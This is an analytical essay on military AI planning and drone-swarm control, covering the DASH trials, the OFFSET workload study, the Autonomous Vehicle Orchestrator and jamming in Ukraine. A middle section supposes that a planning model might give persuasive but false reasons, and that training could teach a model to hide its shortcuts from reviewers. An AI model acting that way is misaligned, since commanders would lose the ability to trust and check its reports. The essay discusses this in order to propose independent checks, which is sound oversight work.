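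Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, was more cautious than the press release. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds while people generated three in 16 minutes, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that matched an infrared weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. Such an error is more dangerous than an absurd one because a tired officer could easily miss it. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, and expected that people would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

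In the third round, in September 2025, the tools had to produce complete courses of action. Six companies and a military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or finding a new base for aircraft after damage to their own. In more unusual ones, one crew had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and another had to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the figures that made DASH well known. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

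### Testing the 97 per cent

The percentages compare the best tool with typical human performance. The best of several results would usually be lower if the trial were repeated, because luck helped produce it. Henley doesn't give viability figures for the other tools or the best human crew, or the number of plans behind either percentage.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, gave them an hour and kept them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real performance data is classified, so everyone used unfamiliar substitutes. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the people forgot or misremembered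 some of what they had read under pressure.

The winning company had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the facts changed, and the time of under a minute presumably doesn't include it. Still, real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, so software that retains all 20 pages would be useful to them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

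The meaning of "viable" is also unclear. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and Henley does not say who the judges were, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. "Viable and tactically valid" sounds closest to the first of the Marines' five tests, whether the force can carry the plan out. A plan can pass that test even if it would lose too many lives for what it achieves.

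The figures also do not show that the tools had overcome the problems with weather seen in the second round. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by telling a crew that an airfield had closed.

The published accounts of DASH don't mention anyone trying to deceive the software. An enemy who knew that it favoured strikes on radars could set up cheap decoy transmitters, and the software might then produce valid plans for bombing them. The Patriot crew who saw a false missile track faced the same problem, since sound procedure is little help when the information is wrong. The Air Force intends to give simulated enemies the same planning tools. But Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the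 Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three planning steps in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes Air Force software that passed data between tools from different companies. The Air Force calls this software an "orchestrator", but it connects programs and does not direct drones. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a task that took the crew 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier could now be done five or six times in the same period with the tool. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund speaks only of "initial trends" towards faster decisions, because analysis of the data was unfinished.

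Errors also accumulate across steps, so a high score on one step doesn't mean the whole plan will be as accurate. If each of three steps is right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody catches mistakes in between, the result is right about 91 per cent of the time (0.97³). Ohlund's team counts 13 steps to an executable plan, which would lower the figure to 67 per cent. The real figure may be higher, because errors may cluster in the same difficult cases and people or later tools may catch some.

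Operators evaluated the MASH tools in front of the developers, who changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve software, but it made the evaluation a poor measure of the tools' performance, because by the second week the developers had adapted them to the operators judging them.

*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further round in September. Veteran operators wrote the scenarios, and the rules of engagement changed during the fight. Ohlund said in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) that the round focused on game theory, with problems that had no perfect answer. These conditions are closer to war, but they make a single viability score harder to defend. Henley reports no figures for speed or viability.

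### An Army brigade keeps AI away from the plan

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division reached almost the opposite conclusion about courses of action. In April 2026 it took AI tools to a training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where it fought a live opposing force. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, did not use AI to develop courses of action because "large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).

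The brigade did use AI before and after that step. At the start, AI tools pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order and drafted parts of the mission analysis for the staff to correct. People then worked out the plan by hand, and AI helped to write it up. Three of the brigade's officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how a planner stood between a whiteboard and a map and explained a defence aloud for twenty minutes. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The brigade produced three full orders this way, each in about 23 hours. Bell said that battalions were ready 72 hours early and that their defence held against three chemical attacks and robots that tried to breach it. There was no brigade without AI to compare it with, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed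 to these results.

The drafts were polished but contained wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, invented control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they did not assume the drafts were correct. However, the officers could report only the errors that somebody noticed.

Bell's view and the DASH results may both be right. The brigade used language models trained on doctrine, whereas a company in DASH could build a tool for one narrow task and have a conventional program calculate routes. Planning an attack through woods and over hills also differs from sending aircraft to a target. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) found that Donovan, a language-model tool that the Army used, had similar weaknesses in calculation and geography.

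Other parts of the Army want AI to help with the plan itself. In July 2026 the Army tested COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action and lets leaders draw their intentions on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the goal of cutting planning time from hours or days to seconds but includes no results.

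### When the stated reasons are incomplete

Planning software can give reasons for its recommendations. In the radar example, the missile came first because 68 is more than 56, which is an exact reason. A language model's explanation is less dependable because the model produces it the same way it produces the plan, one fragment of text at a time, from internal calculations that nobody can simply read. The explanation may be accurate, but the process doesn't guarantee it.

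Training could even make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalised a model for taking shortcuts, such as skipping a calculation, and applied the penalty to its written reasoning too, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about the ones it takes. In either case, someone reading the reasoning would find fewer shortcuts.

Something similar could happen to a planning tool. Suppose its developers reward explanations that officers find convincing, and officers like those that refer to the commander's intent. The tool may recommend an airstrike because most plans in its training data began with one, but cite the commander's intent as the reason. An officer would then read a sensible reason that had no effect on the recommendation. There is no evidence that this happened in DASH. Ohlund's team watched for hallucinations and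 observed none, but that check would not detect this problem, because every sentence in such an explanation could be true.

### What a commander can check

A commander can find out whether a plan breaks a rule without knowing how the software arrived at it. A separate, simple program can check fuel, range, deadlines and no-strike areas. It should not take its data from the planning tool, or it may repeat the same error, as the Patriot batteries may have done when they agreed about the F/A-18.

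The tool can also list its assumptions, with the source and age of each. In the radar example, an officer who read "clear sky, forecast six hours old" would know to ask a pilot about the weather. Assumptions that nobody thought to write down are harder to catch. The infrared plan's list would have had no line about weather, so someone who knows the weapon should read it.

A third check is to change an input and run the software again. Once cloud has ruled out the infrared missile, the bomb leads the jamming aircraft by 56 points to 50. If each minute of delay costs two points instead of one, jamming leads by 42 to 31. Jamming overtakes the bomb at about 1.35 points a minute, so the choice depends on how much time matters, which the commander may know better than the software does. For example, if friendly jets will fly into the radar's range in fifteen minutes, a bomb that arrives in twenty-five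 is too late to protect them. The commander can also ask what happens if the radar is a decoy or the tanker aircraft doesn't arrive.

An officer using a language model should first run the same input several times, because the answer may change even when nothing else does. Rerunning the tool with changed inputs tests what it does, so the test works even if the tool's stated reasons are false, but it covers only the changes somebody thinks of trying.

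Checking the plans uses up much of the time that the software saves. In the second DASH, software produced ten plans in eight seconds. If an officer needed two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to write three plans of their own. Checking only the top three would take about six minutes. That is less than half the crew's time but far from 400 times faster, and it depends on the software having ranked a good plan in the top three.

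### More time to think, or less practice at it

The brigade's officers argue that AI gives commanders "cognitive time". When software drafts the orders and keeps the timelines consistent, people can spend longer thinking about the enemy, the ground and the risks. Bell said the brigade used the time it saved for more war-gaming. The brigade's executive officer also had AI write awkward questions to put to the staff about the plan, such as what would happen if the main attack got through thirty minutes early. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* similarly credits an AI agent with uncovering blind spots in students' plans.

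Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, fear that reliance on AI will weaken the judgement it is supposed to support. In a game at the Army War College in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, an AI system then running on GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked good but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw after thirty minutes, yet one of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but that might make people even more willing to defer to them.

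Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent. Their evidence is that Donovan never mentioned Taiwan in an exercise about a Chinese cyberattack. This is weak evidence, because the students didn't mention Taiwan either, and one exercise with a model from 2024 shows little about what later models can do. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that both games are anecdotal.

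The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Wilcox and Metcalf want people to think about a problem before they consult AI. The brigade at Fort Polk used AI from the start to sort through the division's order, but people devised the courses of action without it. DASH is moving in another direction. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that with a human "on the loop", the computer would make, prioritise and sequence all the recommendations and the human would make some final decisions. If nothing happens until that person approves, most people would still say the human is in the loop. But the person is choosing among the computer's recommendations, and may never have considered the problem without them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. To build on them, a planner needs to be able to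 tell which 20 per cent is missing.

The section chiefs at Fort Polk could spot an invented control measure because they had learned to plan without AI. Officers who have always started from an AI draft may miss such errors. None of the trials tests this, since DASH rounds last about two weeks and skills fade over years. The brigade's officers recommend that staffs regularly rehearse planning without their tools, in case the network fails. If the Army scored those rehearsals, it could compare staffs that rely heavily on AI with staffs that don't, and see whether the heavy users' judgement is getting worse.

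## One operator and many drones in the OFFSET trials and the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

Once a commander has chosen a plan, someone must turn it into tasks for particular vehicles. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that each American military drone still needs at least one trained operator, who must direct it constantly in all but the most basic tasks. The Pentagon wants an orchestrator that would let one person direct many drones at once.

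The best public evidence on whether one person can manage so many drones comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a US research programme. In its last field trial, in November 2021, one commander at a time directed a swarm of about 100 small drones and ground robots, some of them simulated. The commanders completed their missions, but in one mission the positions on the screen were half a minute out of date.

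### From one order to many tasks

An orchestrator first splits an order into tasks and works out what each one requires. In OFFSET, an order to survey a building required four drones with forward-facing cameras to look at the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera to look at the roof (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*).

The software then decides which vehicle takes which task. Suppose the brigade at the river wants a camera over the bridge, the village and a crossroads, and has three drones in the air. These are their flight times in minutes:

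| Drone | Bridge | Village | Crossroads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 7 |

The simplest rule assigns each task, in order, to the nearest free drone. A goes to the bridge, C to the village and B to the crossroads. The drones fly for 26 minutes in total, and nobody sees the crossroads for the first 12.

In a simple auction, each drone's software bids its flight time for every task, and the lowest bid wins. Drone A wins the bridge with 4 minutes. C then wins the crossroads with 7, the lowest remaining bid, which leaves B with the village at 11. The total is now 22 minutes.

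A better auction takes account of how much further each drone would have to fly if it lost its first choice. The bridge is the nearest place for both A and B, and the village is the second nearest. The village is 2 minutes further than the bridge for A, but 6 minutes further for B. B therefore makes the stronger bid and gets the bridge, A takes the village and C takes the crossroads. The total falls to 18 minutes, and all three places have a camera within 7 minutes. There are only six ways to match three drones to three tasks, and none of the others has a lower total. Ten drones and ten tasks can be matched in more than 3.6 million ways, so software needs a shortcut such as an auction.

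The drones must also stay out of each other's way. In OFFSET, each drone climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and planned its own route. If another vehicle blocked the route, the drone hovered and used up battery power while it looked for a new route.

Finally, the software has to reassign tasks when it loses a drone. Suppose the enemy shoots down B over the bridge. A could get there from the village in 5 minutes, and C from the crossroads in 8. Software that minimises flight time will send A and leave the village without a camera. But the commander has forbidden anyone to fire into the village, so watching it may matter more than saving 3 minutes. The software can allow for this only if somebody has specified how much each task matters. The operator can object only if the screen shows that the village has lost its camera as well as that the bridge has regained one.

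### Central and distributed coordination

With central coordination, one computer collects every drone's position and assigns all the tasks. It can compare all the options and keep a single record of who did what, but it depends on its communication link to each drone. If A loses contact on its way to the village, the computer has no way to check whether A is still doing its job. It can wait, and perhaps leave the village unwatched, or it can send C, and perhaps have two drones in the same place. Meanwhile, A carries on with its last order or follows a preset rule, such as returning to base. If the central computer itself fails, no drone gets a new task.

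With distributed coordination, the drones divide the tasks by exchanging bids, so no single failure stops the whole group. But they can agree only if their messages get through. Suppose jamming cuts A off from B and C before the auction starts. A receives no rival bids and flies to the bridge. B and C receive nothing from A, so they choose the best plan for two drones, which sends B to the bridge and C to the crossroads. Two drones now watch the bridge and none watches the village, although every drone followed its rules. An operator with a link to only one of the two groups may not find out until the jamming stops.

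Real systems often mix central and distributed control. The OFFSET team that Brown and Adams describe used a central dispatcher, a program that gave each task to the nearest free vehicles with the right equipment, which then planned their own routes. The vehicles communicated through a mobile-phone (LTE) base station that needed a clear line of sight, so they regularly lost contact behind buildings.

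### How many drones can one person manage?

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. A common estimate is:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a drone can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's time, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While the operator helps one drone, the other nine work alone.

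This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the drones need help in turn, at even intervals. Even then, an operator with ten drones is busy all the time. If each drone needed help at random for a tenth of the time, two or more would need it at once about 26 per cent of the time, ignoring any backlog. In practice the requests cluster, because the same jamming or gust of wind affects many drones. If all ten need help together, the last one waits nine minutes, and a small drone's battery may last only ten to twenty minutes.

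The fan-out also falls when something goes wrong. Under jamming, for example, a drone might manage alone for only two minutes, and each intervention might take two minutes because the operator first has to work out what is happening. The fan-out is then 2 ÷ 2 + 1 = 2, so the operator can manage only two of the ten drones.

Software can help the operator choose where to look. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which robot people chose to take over when they had only a few, and trained software to predict their choice in a larger fleet. This helped with a simulated navigation task in a study with twelve participants. The software saves the operator time scanning the fleet, but the operator can still take over only one robot at a time, and now depends on the software to identify the robot in trouble.

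By this formula, one person could manage 100 robots that each needed help every ten minutes only if each intervention took about six seconds. Julie Adams, an Oregon State University roboticist who worked on OFFSET, says in the university's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that large swarms are possible because the robots recover from most problems themselves. For example, an OFFSET drone with a low battery could call its own replacement. The commander also gave orders to whole groups, so one intervention could serve many vehicles.

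### The OFFSET trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started OFFSET in 2017. According to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, the goal was for infantry units to use swarms of 250 or more drones in cities. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, two defence contractors, each led a team that built a swarm and tested it in mock towns, most of them on military bases. The fourth trial took place at Leschi Town, a training site in Washington state, according to DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020).

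The Raytheon team used commercial vehicles that cost between $750 and $3,900 each. In the third trial, it had up to 55 drones and 30 ground robots. It had hoped to bring 250 vehicles to the last trial, at Fort Campbell, but had 183. The two teams together fielded more than 300, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

The mission was to search the town, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed codes on walls, roofs and boxes stood for enemies, bombs, civilians and intelligence. When a camera read a code, the software looked up what it meant. Some codes came with radio beacons that could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

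This made recognition far easier than it is in war, because a code either matches an entry in a table or doesn't. Real objects are ambiguous, and enemies hide. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by disguising themselves as trees or moving under cardboard boxes. OFFSET therefore tested whether a person could direct a swarm, but not the harder job of judging whether the swarm had found the right target.

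### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard the commander's job was at the last trial. They answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a building with no view of the swarm. The team prepared a plan before each mission, and the commander could start it in stages. The commander could also give new orders, called tactics, such as "survey this building", and either specify which vehicles to use or let the dispatcher choose them.

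A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software used these signals to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 per cent) showed overload, equivalent to about half an hour out of seventeen hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Eight of the shifts had some overload, and the longest continuous period lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds.

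The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, the commander tried to get as many vehicles moving as possible during a 35-minute visit by important guests, and 16 per cent of the estimates from that period showed overload. Starting the prepared plan took little effort, but the commander then had to free vehicles that were blocking each other, find out which ones had been knocked out in the scenario, and send up more.

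The longest spell came the following day, when the network kept failing and the commander was trying to give orders that would not go through. The size of the swarm had little to do with it, since the team had restarted the system with only thirty simulated vehicles. The fan-out formula counts the help that robots need, but here the software connecting the commander to the robots needed more help than they did.

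Later in that shift, the team launched real drones in wind gusts of 28 miles per hour, and drones of one model began falling out of the sky almost at once. The commander's screen was not receiving the vehicles' positions, so the commander could not begin ordering that model home until about six minutes into the mission. In terms of the timing condition, the decision was easy, and nearly all the time was spent restoring the commander's ability to see and give orders.

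In another case, the position data fell at least half a minute behind, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. A drone flying at ten metres per second covers 300 metres in half a minute. The operator in the ambulance example had seventeen seconds to stop an attack, so with a thirty-second delay even a skilled operator could not have stopped it.

That commander also described feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher to choose vehicles. The dispatcher treated real and simulated drones alike, so the commander once had to pick out only the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the real drones. In the Oregon State University interview, Adams says that the commanders denied ever feeling unable to continue, but the comments in the study are less reassuring.

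### How far the "yes" goes

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so ordinary soldiers with a few weeks' training might do worse. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger, ran the dispatcher and revived vehicles, and a colleague told the commander which tactics to issue. The trial shows that one person can relay orders to a large swarm, but it took a team to keep the swarm running.

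The figure of 100 also needs qualification. During the visit, the commander launched 74 physical vehicles, many of them more than once. The total for the shift reached 103 different vehicles after the team added 30 simulated ones, which didn't block each other or crash. On the last day, the team placed 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

The workload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers did not measure visual workload, which was probably the largest part of the job. They instead used average values from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. These values did not rise when the screen got crowded, which may have hidden some overload. But stress raises the heart rate, which seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3 per cent.

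Even an exact workload figure would be a poor measure of safety, since a commander can be relaxed while looking at outdated positions. The study did not measure how quickly the commanders noticed faults or how many they missed. It also could not test boredom, the main problem for Patriot crews, because shifts lasted at most three and a half hours and the commanders were busy throughout. None of the workload estimates were low enough to count as underload.

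### Why swarms are hard to predict

A swarm can surprise the people who built it even when every vehicle follows simple rules. In simulations of traffic jams among OFFSET drones, Brown and Adams found that drones parked two metres apart at the start blocked each other less often than drones parked further apart, but the jams lasted much longer and fewer drones got away from the launch area. The best number of launch waves also depended on which buildings the drones had to survey. Two waves worked best for one set of buildings but not for another in the same town.

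Chance adds to the difficulty because the route-planning software searched partly at random, so the same order could produce different routes. A small early difference can then spread, because a drone that hovers for ten seconds may block a second, which blocks a third.

The researchers also compared the real swarm on 16 November with twenty simulations of the same plan. The overall pattern was similar, with 31 blockages in the first minutes of the real shift and an average of 38 in the simulations. But many of the simulated blockages occurred around one building where the real swarm had none. The simulator did not include the enemies who, in the scenario, defended that building and knocked out the drones before they could get in each other's way.

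Reconstructing what a swarm did can be just as hard, even for a research team that wants good data and has nothing to hide. Brown and Adams chose 16 November partly because the network had no outages that day and the logs were consistent. When vehicles lost contact, the system didn't log their positions, so the records were worst for the moments an investigator would most want to see. On the last day, the logs left out the tactics in the mission plan and didn't identify which of the two commanders gave each order. The count of vehicles with a task never went down.

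After a real accident, gaps like these could leave the operator unfairly blamed. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that when nobody has settled responsibility in advance, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the system. If the log records that an operator pressed "start" but not that the dispatcher picked the wrong vehicle, the operator will find it hard to prove they weren't at fault.

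### What the screen can do

The OFFSET commander saw a three-dimensional model of the town, a bit like a table-top map. When the commander pointed at a vehicle, an icon showed its battery level, equipment, current task and planned route, and whether its position was up to date. Vehicles on the same task had the same colour, and the commander could stop the whole task from a list. A voice announced failures, and the screen hid less important objects unless the commander asked for them.

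Adams thinks hiding detail is essential. She compares the commander to someone at a cash machine, who wants the money and doesn't need to know how the bank moves it. This is a good argument for routine matters such as battery changes, but it is weaker when the hidden detail would reveal a mistake. In 2003, one more tab on a Patriot screen would have shown whether the "missile" was moving at the speed of an aircraft. Longo points out that software has already filtered and ranked whatever the operator sees, so a designer who decides what to leave out also decides what the operator can notice.

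The OFFSET team tried live video in earlier trials and found it of little use outdoors. The pictures were poor, the network could carry only a few feeds, and vehicles often lost contact. An operator with a hundred drones could not watch a hundred videos anyway.

The failures at Fort Campbell suggest some simpler improvements. A drone's symbol could fade or spread into a circle as its last report gets older, so that a position from thirty seconds ago looks uncertain. When the software moves a drone to a new task, it could show the task the drone has left. It could also combine fifty alarms with one cause into a single message, such as "base station down, 50 drones affected", so that the operator could deal with the cause instead of opening fifty icons. These changes would need testing with operators under pressure, since every extra signal also takes some of their attention.

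### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched a competition to develop the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with up to $100 million in awards. Its partners were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for unmanned systems. The software is meant to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into commands for machines, and it must work with vehicles from any maker (DIU, 2026).

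The competition is a series of increasingly difficult sprints, and a company that fails one is eliminated. Breaking Defense reports that companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, and that the later stages were to follow over about six months.

The competition was still running in November. On the 19th, the Department of War announced that it had "advanced" the programme, but it named no companies and gave no performance figures, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department will publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, reducing an operator's workload is a goal, and there is no public evidence that the software achieves it.

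The biggest change from OFFSET is the planned use of ordinary language. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants operators to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain words instead of clicking through menus. This would remove some of the work that overloaded the OFFSET commanders, who found it tedious to pick vehicles and place waypoints by hand.

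But the menus also made the commander fill in the details. If the order is instead "Watch the bridge until dawn and stay away from the village," software has to fill them in. It has to turn "away" into a distance, which could be 200 metres or two kilometres. It also has to determine whether "until dawn" allows a gap while one drone replaces another, and which part of the order takes priority if wind pushes a drone towards the village. A human subordinate might ask, or might know from experience. Software may simply pick a value, and the resulting plan could be efficient and avoid collisions but still not do what the commander meant.

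A partial remedy is for the software to read its interpretation of the order back to the operator before any drone moves. For example, it might list three drones in rotation, none within 500 metres of the village, no gap longer than a minute, and a return to base if the link fails. The operator could correct a number in seconds. Operators might approve a long list without reading it, so the software should put the details it inferred first and leave out whatever the operator specified.

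Donovan also says that the human must be someone who "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This is a much higher standard than low workload. An examiner could test it during a trial by freezing the screen and asking the operator which drones have lost contact, what each group will do next and why one of them turned back. If the published results report only how many vehicles one person launched, they will not show whether the operator had this understanding, which is the more important half of Donovan's requirement.

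### Hivemind and the mixed-drone tests

Companies already sell parts of such a system. The American firm Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that runs on board an unmanned aircraft and flies it in place of a pilot. Shield AI (2026) claims Hivemind can steer around moving obstacles, carry out tactics with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions, whereas an ordinary autopilot follows a fixed route.

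In June 2026, Shield AI and the drone maker Destinus announced a test in Oklahoma. By the companies' account, in MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026), a V-BAT drone relayed messages between a ground station and several Destinus Hornets, which are interceptors that destroy other drones. The team loaded the mission plans before take-off and sent changes during the flight to see whether Hivemind could adapt the routes. On 15 June, Shield AI (2026) announced a further test, in Segovia, Spain, in which it says Hornets carried out coordinated strikes.

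Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* points out that the armed services own drones from many makers, with different data links and software, and that a common layer could let these drones work together without the services having to replace them all. Using the V-BAT as a relay extends the operator's reach, but losing it could cut off every Hornet that has no other route to the ground station.

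These are company claims about demonstrations that the companies arranged themselves, though a customer provides some support. In NAVAIR (2026), a US Navy programme leader describes a flight with Shield AI as the first in which the team flew a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's visual range. This is evidence that the software can fly an aircraft without constant steering, but not that one person can understand what a whole group of aircraft is doing.

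### Integration and testing

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists integration and testing among eight barriers that slow the US military's use of AI. He considers swarming in Ukraine immature, with at least one pilot still in control, and quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone company who in January 2026 called the state of swarming "overstated". Steckler thinks a major war would remove many of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but that integrating these tools at scale would still be highly complex.

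In the OFFSET trials, the robots, dispatcher, headset and phone network each worked on some days. The worst moments came when one of them stopped communicating with the others, and each restart of the network meant restarting the dispatcher and every vehicle. This happened even though a single team had prepared all five types of vehicle itself. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator has to work with vehicles that its makers did not build, and a software update to any one of them could break the connection.

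Small drones also have weak computers. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models able to run on such devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Even an orchestrator that assigns tasks perfectly will send drones to the wrong place if their models detect a truck that isn't there.

Rare failures take the longest to test for, and they matter most when the vehicles carry weapons. If a swarm completes twenty trials without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive clean trials, and in principle they would have to start again after any change that affects how the swarm behaves. Simulation can provide that many trials at low cost, but it tests only for the dangers programmed into it. Steckler therefore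 argues against cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity to gain speed, and wants more money for test sites and for teams that play the enemy.

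## Drone coordination in Ukraine when links are jammed

In the OFFSET trials, the network between the commander and the robots failed by accident, but in Ukraine both armies deliberately jam the radio signals that steer drones. Both have responded by moving part of the operator's job onto the drone. Usually the software only keeps the drone on a target that a person has already picked, but reports published in 2026 also describe drones that picked targets themselves, including a Russian one that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

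Drones that can find and strike a target without an operator's continuous control are still rare. They number in the thousands, while people steer millions of others. About 200,000 remote-controlled drones take off in Ukraine every month, according to *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Petraeus and Flanagan, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs.

### One target, from detection to strike

Ukrainian units share Delta, a web-based map of the battle that combines information from many kinds of sensors. Delta includes AI software called Avengers, which scans video from drones and cameras and marks whatever looks like enemy equipment.

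Suppose a Russian howitzer stands at the edge of a wood. This example is invented, but its main steps follow the descriptions in The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* and in *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026).

A commander decides where to send a reconnaissance drone. The drone's video reaches Delta, where Avengers marks a shape under the trees as artillery. An analyst decides whether the mark is right, since the shape could be a wreck or a dummy. An officer then decides whether the target is worth one of the unit's scarce munitions. If the unit has drone-coordination software, the software works out which drone is best placed to attack, given its position, payload and chances of surviving. The operator checks the target on the video and decides whether to strike. Afterwards, someone watches the footage and decides whether to send another drone.

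Formally, people make all five decisions here, but Avengers has a large effect on the analyst, who has many video feeds and will mostly look at what the software has marked. A howitzer that Avengers misses may never come up for a decision.

A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says Avengers can mark up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour. It warns that exhausted analysts may approve marks they cannot properly check. The weekly figure alone doesn't prove this, because five people could check 12,000 marks in a 40-hour week if each took a minute. The trouble would come when many marks arrived at once. If one headquarters received 300 in the first hour of a Russian assault, a single analyst would have 12 seconds for each.

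In March 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said it would open millions of drone videos to Ukrainian and allied companies for training AI, according to The New York Times' *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026). If each video lasted ten minutes, one person would need about 19 years to watch one million of them nonstop.

### How jamming cuts the link

A radio-controlled drone depends on two signals: the operator's commands go out to it, and its video comes back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. The jammer need not be powerful, because radio waves weaken with the square of the distance they travel, and an attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy. In open air, the drone receives the two in roughly this proportion:

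jamming ÷ commands = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose a drone's operator is ten kilometres from a tank that carries a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter. When the drone is halfway to the tank, it receives the jamming and the operator's commands at equal strength. With one kilometre to go, the jamming is 81 times stronger than the commands, and at 100 metres it is nearly 10,000 times stronger. The link therefore tends to fail just as the operator is taking aim. Radios that hop between frequencies can hold out longer, but enough jamming makes them fail too.

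Spoofing is a different attack. The enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals, and the drone miscalculates where it is.

Petraeus, a retired American general, and Flanagan write that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones knowing the enemy will jam or spoof their links within minutes. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, but the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

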